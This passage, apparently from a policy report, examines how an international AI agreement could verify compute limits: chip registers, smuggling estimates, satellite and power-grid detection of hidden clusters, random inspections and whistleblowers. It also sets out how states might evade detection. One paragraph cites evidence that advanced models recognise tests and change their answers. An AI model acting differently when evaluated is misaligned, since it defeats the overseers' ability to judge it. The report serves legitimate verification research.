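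unexplained compute = estimated total use of the chips − compute needed for the declared work

Inspectors would also need to rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Otherwise an owner could make the records add up by declaring invented tasks.

The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three could help with every subgoal and would need little preparation. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. But it is uncertain how well the three sources would work. A defector exposed Iraq's calutrons, while staff in its biological program stuck to a false story for years.

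Secrecy makes declared data centers harder to inspect than declared nuclear sites were. A uranium inventory reveals little about how to build a better reactor. To check how an owner used its chips, inspectors may have to test the trained model, its data and its code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues want special hardware to run these tests and release only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted an early version of this technology with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that current versions can be hacked.

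The location of a data center is less sensitive than what it is used for. A 2023 study by Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though each could have used the information to choose targets. Governments might therefore agree to register clusters before they agree to show what the clusters do.

### How uranium and chips differ

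| Point of comparison | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trace left behind | Particles that can last for years and show the enrichment level | Heat and power use while running; no isotopic residue afterwards |
| Concentration of supply | Many countries have uranium, and some can build their own enrichment machines | Taiwan makes most AI chips, and very few firms control the key steps |
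| Count of existing stock | Decades of state accounts, checked by inspectors | No international register |
| Dual use | Enrichment level helps distinguish reactor fuel from weapon material | The same chips can do permitted and banned work |
| Speed of change | The significant quantity has stayed fixed for decades | The compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year |
| What a small hidden amount can do | Much less than a significant quantity is unlikely to make a bomb | A small cluster trains slowly, but may run a model trained elsewhere |

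The lack of a lasting trace is a serious weakness. Inspectors found uranium at Varamin about 17 years after the suspected work there. But if a state removed the chips from a secret data center, inspectors would be in much the same position as the first team at Tarmiya. They might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but nothing to show which chips had been there or what anyone had trained on them.

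AI inspectors would therefore depend more on arriving quickly. A state could not dismantle an enrichment plant on a day's notice, but a crew could move a few servers in an afternoon. Two servers of a common type are enough to reach the 16-chip limit.

Concentrated chip supply would be AI inspectors' best advantage. Iraq could produce its own uranium concentrate and could machine magnet castings in its own factories. But a state that wants leading AI chips has to buy them from a supply chain that passes through a handful of companies, unless it can build an entire chip industry. Inspectors at those companies could record each chip before its buyer could hide it. This would work only for future production, and Ansari warns that the dominance of so few firms may be ending.

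Scher and colleagues argue that governments should look for chips already sold, even if new chips soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. A government that hid 20,000 chips before the register opened would still have them after the world's stock had doubled.

### A limit that loses its meaning

The nuclear significant quantity is based on the physics of a bomb, and better engineering has not changed it much. AI has no such fixed quantity. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. The table below applies this rate to their training limit, assuming the trend continues.

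| Years after the agreement starts | Compute for the same ability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After four years, an undeclared cluster of legal size could do in nine days the training that once took two years. The agency could lower the limit each year, but it would have to find ever smaller clusters and eventually monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. The compute needed for training also falls unevenly. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

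Their remedy is to restrict research on better algorithms. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they consider feasible because perhaps only tens of thousands of people at most can do this work. The restriction would go well beyond the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report certain nuclear research but does not forbid it. Because research takes up little space, the restriction would also bring back the problem that compute limits were meant to avoid.

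Baker and colleagues are more modest about verification, and doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They think inspectors could monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepared defenses against abilities that would later spread.

### What an AI version of the Additional Protocol would need

An AI agreement would need three parts of the nuclear system, adapted to chips.

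The first part would be declarations along the whole supply chain. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start when factories make the logic and memory chips and continue through packaging, sale and installation. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, it would have to stop making AI chips. This is much stricter than the nuclear protocol, under which exporters report listed equipment after shipping it.

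Inspectors could then compare one company's figures with another's. Suppose a factory reports that it has delivered 5,000 chips to a cloud company over two years. The company lists 4,200 in its register and has certificates for 100 that it destroyed, which leaves 700 unaccounted for. Unlike the uranium in a plant, whole chips can be counted exactly, so measurement error cannot explain the gap. But this comparison would not detect chips that a smuggler bought through an unmonitored factory or that a government hid before the register began.

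The 700 missing chips would justify the second part, a visit to an undeclared place. The nuclear protocol requires inspectors at such a place to take samples first, which would make no sense for chips. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need to enter at once, look for servers, read serial numbers and check the power supply. They might not have to look at any model or code, since finding an unregistered cluster would already prove a violation.

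Scher and colleagues call these visits "challenge inspections", after those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their draft lets an Executive Council approve them. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus for any new action. These voting rules appear to let either country block an inspection on its own territory. No single member can block the IAEA's Board in this way, and an effective AI protocol would need to remove or limit this veto.

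Outside information would be the third part. Under the draft, the United States and China are expected to keep using their own satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence, and whistleblowers are protected. This suits those two countries better than others because they have large intelligence services. Smaller members would need a technical staff able to test an accusation before acting on it, as the IAEA tested American claims about Iraq in 2003.

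If chips could reliably report their location and use, they could eventually replace some inspection visits. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on in-person inspections.

### Who would agree to it

Iraq admitted the Action Team under ceasefire terms after losing a war. Nobody can impose similar terms on the United States or China, and both have a veto in the Security Council. The Additional Protocol is a better guide to what states accept voluntarily, but it mainly binds countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to begin with the countries furthest ahead in AI.

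Arms control between Washington and Moscow is therefore a closer precedent. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty, which reduced both sides' long-range nuclear forces, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Each side accepted them because it wanted to inspect the other. Brazil and Argentina accepted each other's nuclear inspectors for a similar reason.

Taiwan would have to take part somehow, since it makes most of the chips, but China does not recognize it as a state. Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet IAEA inspectors apply nuclear safeguards there under an arrangement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

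It is much less certain whether the leading countries want any of this. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to stick to exchanging technical practices and not to attempt an arms-control deal.

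*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a more limited bargain, in which two rivals agree to warn each other of very large training runs. This might work if both expected to keep developing AI and neither thought a short lead would last. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to reveal what it was doing. Many supporters of strict limits see an agreement as urgent because they believe AI could bring such dominance, but by Daley's reasoning, a leading country that shared this belief would be less likely to sign.

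Baker and colleagues reply that governments can change their minds quickly after a shock, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led rivals to cooperate. Scher and colleagues add that a country outside the agreement could lose access to chips. That threat is stronger than the one nuclear suppliers can make, because a country can mine uranium at home but would struggle to make advanced chips. The threat would work well against smaller countries but much less well against China, which is building its own chip industry, or the United States, whose companies design many of the chips.

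### Arguments over the analogy

People who think verification can work point first to the physical scale of AI development. Developing an advanced model takes thousands of chips running for months, in buildings that need power, cooling and staff. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six sources of evidence could eventually reveal a violation on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to avoid detection. They had trouble finding an evasion tactic with no plausible countermeasure, but many of the countermeasures are still only proposals.

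Daley does not dispute that monitors could see large training runs, but worries about what else they would see. To check that a run stayed below a limit, they might ask how many chips a data center has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilize its computing power and where its weak points are. The country would then restrict what it shares, which would leave doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use those doubts to demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow again. Better AI tools for analyzing the data would help with spying as well as inspection.

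Daley's main historical example is the 1963 negotiation on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty the government would accept and was not derived from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

As a partial, technical answer, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what left the building. Scientists from both sides could test these systems before negotiations begin, as an international group did for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty. Daley accepts that some secrets would still leak. The cycle is a plausible forecast, but START shows that rivals can escape it when both badly want to know what the other is doing.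 AI data centers would be a harder test than missile silos because one building can hold commercial, military and scientific work.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) challenges the analogy on different grounds, arguing that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but no instrument measures what an AI model can do. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites evidence that advanced models can recognize a test with up to 80% accuracy and change their answers. Someone judging a very advanced model might need to be as capable as the model, a problem nuclear inspectors do not have.

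Supporters of compute limits can reply that they propose counting chips because nobody can measure a model's abilities well. That answers only part of the objection, since the link between compute and ability weakens every year. Daley adds that developers can get new abilities from an existing model by giving it more computing time to reason, with no new training run to declare.

Rost's objection is most damaging to subgoal 1.B, under which inspectors must judge whether an honestly declared model is safe enough to meet the rules. It matters much less for subgoal 2.B, because a hall full of unregistered chips is a violation regardless of what the models on them can do.

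## How well hidden computing clusters could be found

No agency has ever searched a country for undeclared AI chips, so estimates of how well a search would work are based on sales counts, tests on data centers that nobody was trying to hide, calculations, and researchers' judgment.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs: controlling declared chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing, because a building that houses a small cluster looks like any other. The eight proposals they compare focus mainly on controlling declared chips. However, if inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before the agreement began.

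### Counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use chip counts from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

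The large data centers that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Public researchers know who owns at least 12 million more, but they have not matched those chips to a building. Most of these are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A treaty agency could ask the owners where their chips are, but the upper limit of a million holds only if the known owners declare all of them.

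Smuggling makes the count less certain. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

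Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first method started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about 25% of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

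The two sets of evidence agree, which is encouraging, but they may include some of the same chips. The total comes from a model and depends heavily on a detection rate nobody has measured. Earlier estimates by other groups are similar, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from one of them, so they are not independent confirmation.

One reported case shows how chip accounts could help inspectors. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own check found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. An inspector with both numbers would have good reason to ask about the other 50,000. The gap alone would not reveal where those chips went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China.

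The Chinese government could probably find and declare many of the smuggled chips, because selling them is legal inside China. Foreign inspectors would have trouble checking the declaration. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so a declaration that left out several hundred thousand could still look plausible.

As AI developers need fewer chips for the same work, each unexplained gap in the chip count matters more, though counting chips gets no harder. If computing needs keep falling threefold a year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 two years from now.

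Even so, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips and only secondarily on looking for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, but Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. Such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly as much electricity as 5,500 American homes use.

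### Satellite images

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the best outward sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that clusters of different sizes would need.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else the equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
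| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive cooling.

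Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample is very small. Even a program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

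A real search would also produce false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would send inspectors to about 5,900 buildings with no hidden cluster.

The sites in the test were not deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government were hiding its clusters, nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. This is a judgment with large uncertainty, by their own account. It is consistent with what happened at Tarmiya, which analysts saw clearly from above but misidentified.

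Under the strictest proposals, inspectors would need to find even sites much smaller than 10,000 chips. At the rate assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 chips would reach the treaty's banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day.

Images are more informative once analysts know where to look. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data center in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and that its computers use 237 MW. The estimate combines satellite images with a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about the chips. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch AI adds that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

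Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to combine images, including infrared, with visits to suspect sites. They also suggest asking suppliers of other specialized data center equipment what they have sold and to whom. At declared data centers, inspectors could compare the building with its design to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can refuse to let them fly over its territory. Ground sensors could pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground ones, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification? (2026)* notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether undersea clusters could be detected.

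Satellite detection will quickly become less useful if current trends continue. Better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these gains cut the power needed almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 100 MW today would need about 21 MW next year and 4 MW the year after, and 4 MW is below the level at which Clymer's program worked. A state with only old, hidden chips would not benefit from more efficient hardware, but better algorithms alone would bring its project down to about 11 MW in two years.

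### Electricity records

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied whether US electricity records could reveal computing clusters far too small for satellites to detect. The study assumes that inspectors can trust the meters, and it excludes clusters that generate their own power.

Parshall first considers a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could go undeclared under the draft treaty. The servers would draw about 16 kilowatts (kW), and cooling would bring the total to about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the cluster would use as much electricity as about 20 homes. Parshall concludes that this load would be obvious on a household meter.

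Commercial customers are harder to sort. Parshall estimates from a government survey that about 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. But most businesses use much less power at night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Only six of 796 measured buildings that averaged 50 kW or more had a nearly constant load in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to look into. This estimate is rough because most of the measured buildings belonged to universities and public bodies.

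Electricity companies have found smaller loads than this. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, to help them find indoor cannabis farms. In British Columbia, the main utility cut electricity theft by over 80%. Much of that theft was by cannabis growers, whose sites Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. But in nearly all the cases Parshall collected, the customers were stealing power or running a business on a household account, which gave the utility its own reason to look for them. It would have no such reason to investigate a cluster whose operator paid the commercial bill.

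Parshall also tested whether instruments could detect a cluster from further up the power line. On the California Institute of Technology campus, analysts could subtract the metered loads of individual buildings from the total supply. The power jump from a hypothetical 16-chip cluster switching on would then have been five to seven times the usual background variation measured there. Nobody has tried the method on an ordinary utility line with a thousand or more customers. False alarms would be a serious problem, because even one a day on each of about 200,000 local power lines in the United States would send inspectors six million a month.

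### How many random visits it would take

A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to find, because the customer's own power use can mask it. Parshall assumes that the records would reveal a cluster that accounted for more than 20% of the customer's load. About 235,000 US sites use enough power for 16 chips to stay below that share. Inspectors would have no way to choose among these sites, so they would visit some at random.

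A developer could spread one training run over many small sites, though the run would lose some efficiency. Using a simulator from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP finished within two years would take 131 sites with 16 chips each.

Suppose inspectors visit a fraction *f* of the 235,000 candidate sites, and every visit to a site with a hidden cluster finds it. Each cluster then has a chance of 1 − *f* of escaping, and the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *f*)¹³¹. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 5%:

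f = 1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 2.26%

Inspecting 2.26% of the 235,000 sites would take about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over two years. This is manageable, since the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The number is this low because inspectors need to find only one of the 131 clusters to prove a violation, though they would still have to find the other 130.

Whether a 95% chance of catching a violator is high enough depends on how the violator's gain compares with the penalty. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, that a rational violator goes ahead if the chance of being caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). A government that valued a secret model at nine times the penalty would go ahead unless its chance of being caught was at least 90%. Raising the inspectors' goal from 95% to 99% would take about 4,060 visits a year.

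The next table shows what happens when the assumptions fail. The first three rows use Parshall's figures, the fourth combines two of Parshall's adjustments, and the remaining rows apply the same formula to different numbers of sites.

| Case | Visits over two years | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit to the right site succeeds | 5,300 | 2,650 |
| Three visits in four succeed | 7,100 | 3,500 |
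| Half of visits succeed | 10,600 | 5,300 |
| Half succeed, and a simple check of meter records misses some clusters | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Inspectors cannot trust the meters and draw from all commercial buildings | 133,000 | 67,000 |
| 65 of the 131 clusters generate their own power off the grid | 10,400 | 5,200 |
| All 131 clusters are off the grid | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A visit could fail because the owner had already moved the equipment or because inspectors did not recognize it. If a visit to the right site succeeds half the time, inspectors need twice as many visits. Parshall chose the success rates of 75% and 50% for illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

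The meter check in the fourth row is more realistic than the 20% rule. Parshall added artificial loads to records from 804 real meters and looked for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use. The check missed 17–26% of clusters that should have been large enough to detect. Inspectors would therefore have to keep many more sites on their list. Parshall expects improved methods to make fewer errors, but has not yet measured their error rates.

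Untrustworthy meters are the biggest problem for a treaty between rival states. A government that hides a cluster may also control the electricity company that supplies the data. Inspectors could then not rule out a building just because its records looked normal. The estimate of 67,000 visits a year covers only commercial buildings, so adding homes and factories would raise it. Trusted instruments on the power lines might reduce the number of visits, but the inspectors would have to install or check them. Parshall's results are therefore much stronger for a government policing its own companies than for one checking a rival.

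Off-grid clusters do not appear in electricity records. If half the clusters have their own power, inspectors can still find the others, but they need nearly twice as many visits. If all the clusters have their own power, visits to ordinary electricity customers are useless, and inspectors have to look for generators, fuel deliveries or heat. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make private generators common and therefore less suspicious.

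Random visits work less well for smaller training runs. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year instead of 2,650. If computing needs fell threefold each year, work that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 10²⁵ in about two years. The draft treaty sets an even lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a violator could reach in about two years with one or two 16-chip clusters. To catch that, inspectors would have to visit 78% to 95% of all candidate sites, or roughly 90,000 to 110,000 a year.

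Larger clusters are much easier to find this way. A cluster of 2,048 chips could on its own complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. It would draw 3.3 MW, and fewer than 1,000 US sites use enough power to hide it, so about 330 successful visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding it. Clymer's program missed every site in this size range. If inspectors can trust the meters, electricity records could cover clusters that are too small for satellite detection.

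### People who know about the project

Inspectors who detect a cluster by its cooling equipment or power use still have to find out what it is for. Someone who works there could tell them its location and purpose. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible and think governments could set them up in less than a year. They recommend asylum for whistleblowers, reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and interviews on neutral ground.

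In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, examines 28 ways to check a ban on advanced AI research. Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. Intelligence agencies could track specialists, money, chip rentals and communications. Because few people can advance the most capable AI, agencies would know roughly whom to watch.

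Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This is good evidence that rewards bring in information about companies, but weaker evidence that they would do so for a secret state project, where an informant may risk prison or worse and has to get a message out of the country.

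A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1% chance each year of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in two years is then 98% with 200 people and 33% with 20. In reality, people on the same project share loyalties and fears, so their decisions are not independent, and a large project can stay secret much longer than this calculation suggests.

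Spreading a project over many sites creates more potential witnesses. Parshall estimates that 131 small clusters would need about one hands-on repair each per year, and one or two technicians could do all of that work. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice unusual equipment. Many would not know what it was for, so they could help only if inspectors had told the public what to look for and where to report it.

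Inspectors can follow up on a lead with interviews and searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. It also lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of buildings, computers and files. Researchers usually keep records of their experiments, so a search could find evidence even after the chips had been removed. Scher also lists lie detectors but concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

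These are all judgments about what would work. Nobody has measured how often a whistleblower program would expose a secret AI project, and the rate would probably differ greatly between countries.

As computing needs fall, human sources should lose their usefulness more slowly than satellite images or electricity records, because they do not depend directly on the size of a cluster. But a smaller project also needs fewer people, so fewer could report it. A 2025 study that Scher cites found that about half of the new methods used in two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher regards clusters that small as effectively undetectable, though developers usually have to repeat promising experiments at a larger scale, which is easier to notice.

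AI systems could also replace many of the researchers. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, and either could reveal it. Scher expects that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need only chips. Such a project would still need people to run the building, but hardly any of them would have to be AI researchers whom an intelligence agency already knew to watch. Scher considers undeclared data centers the hardest problem for any agreement.
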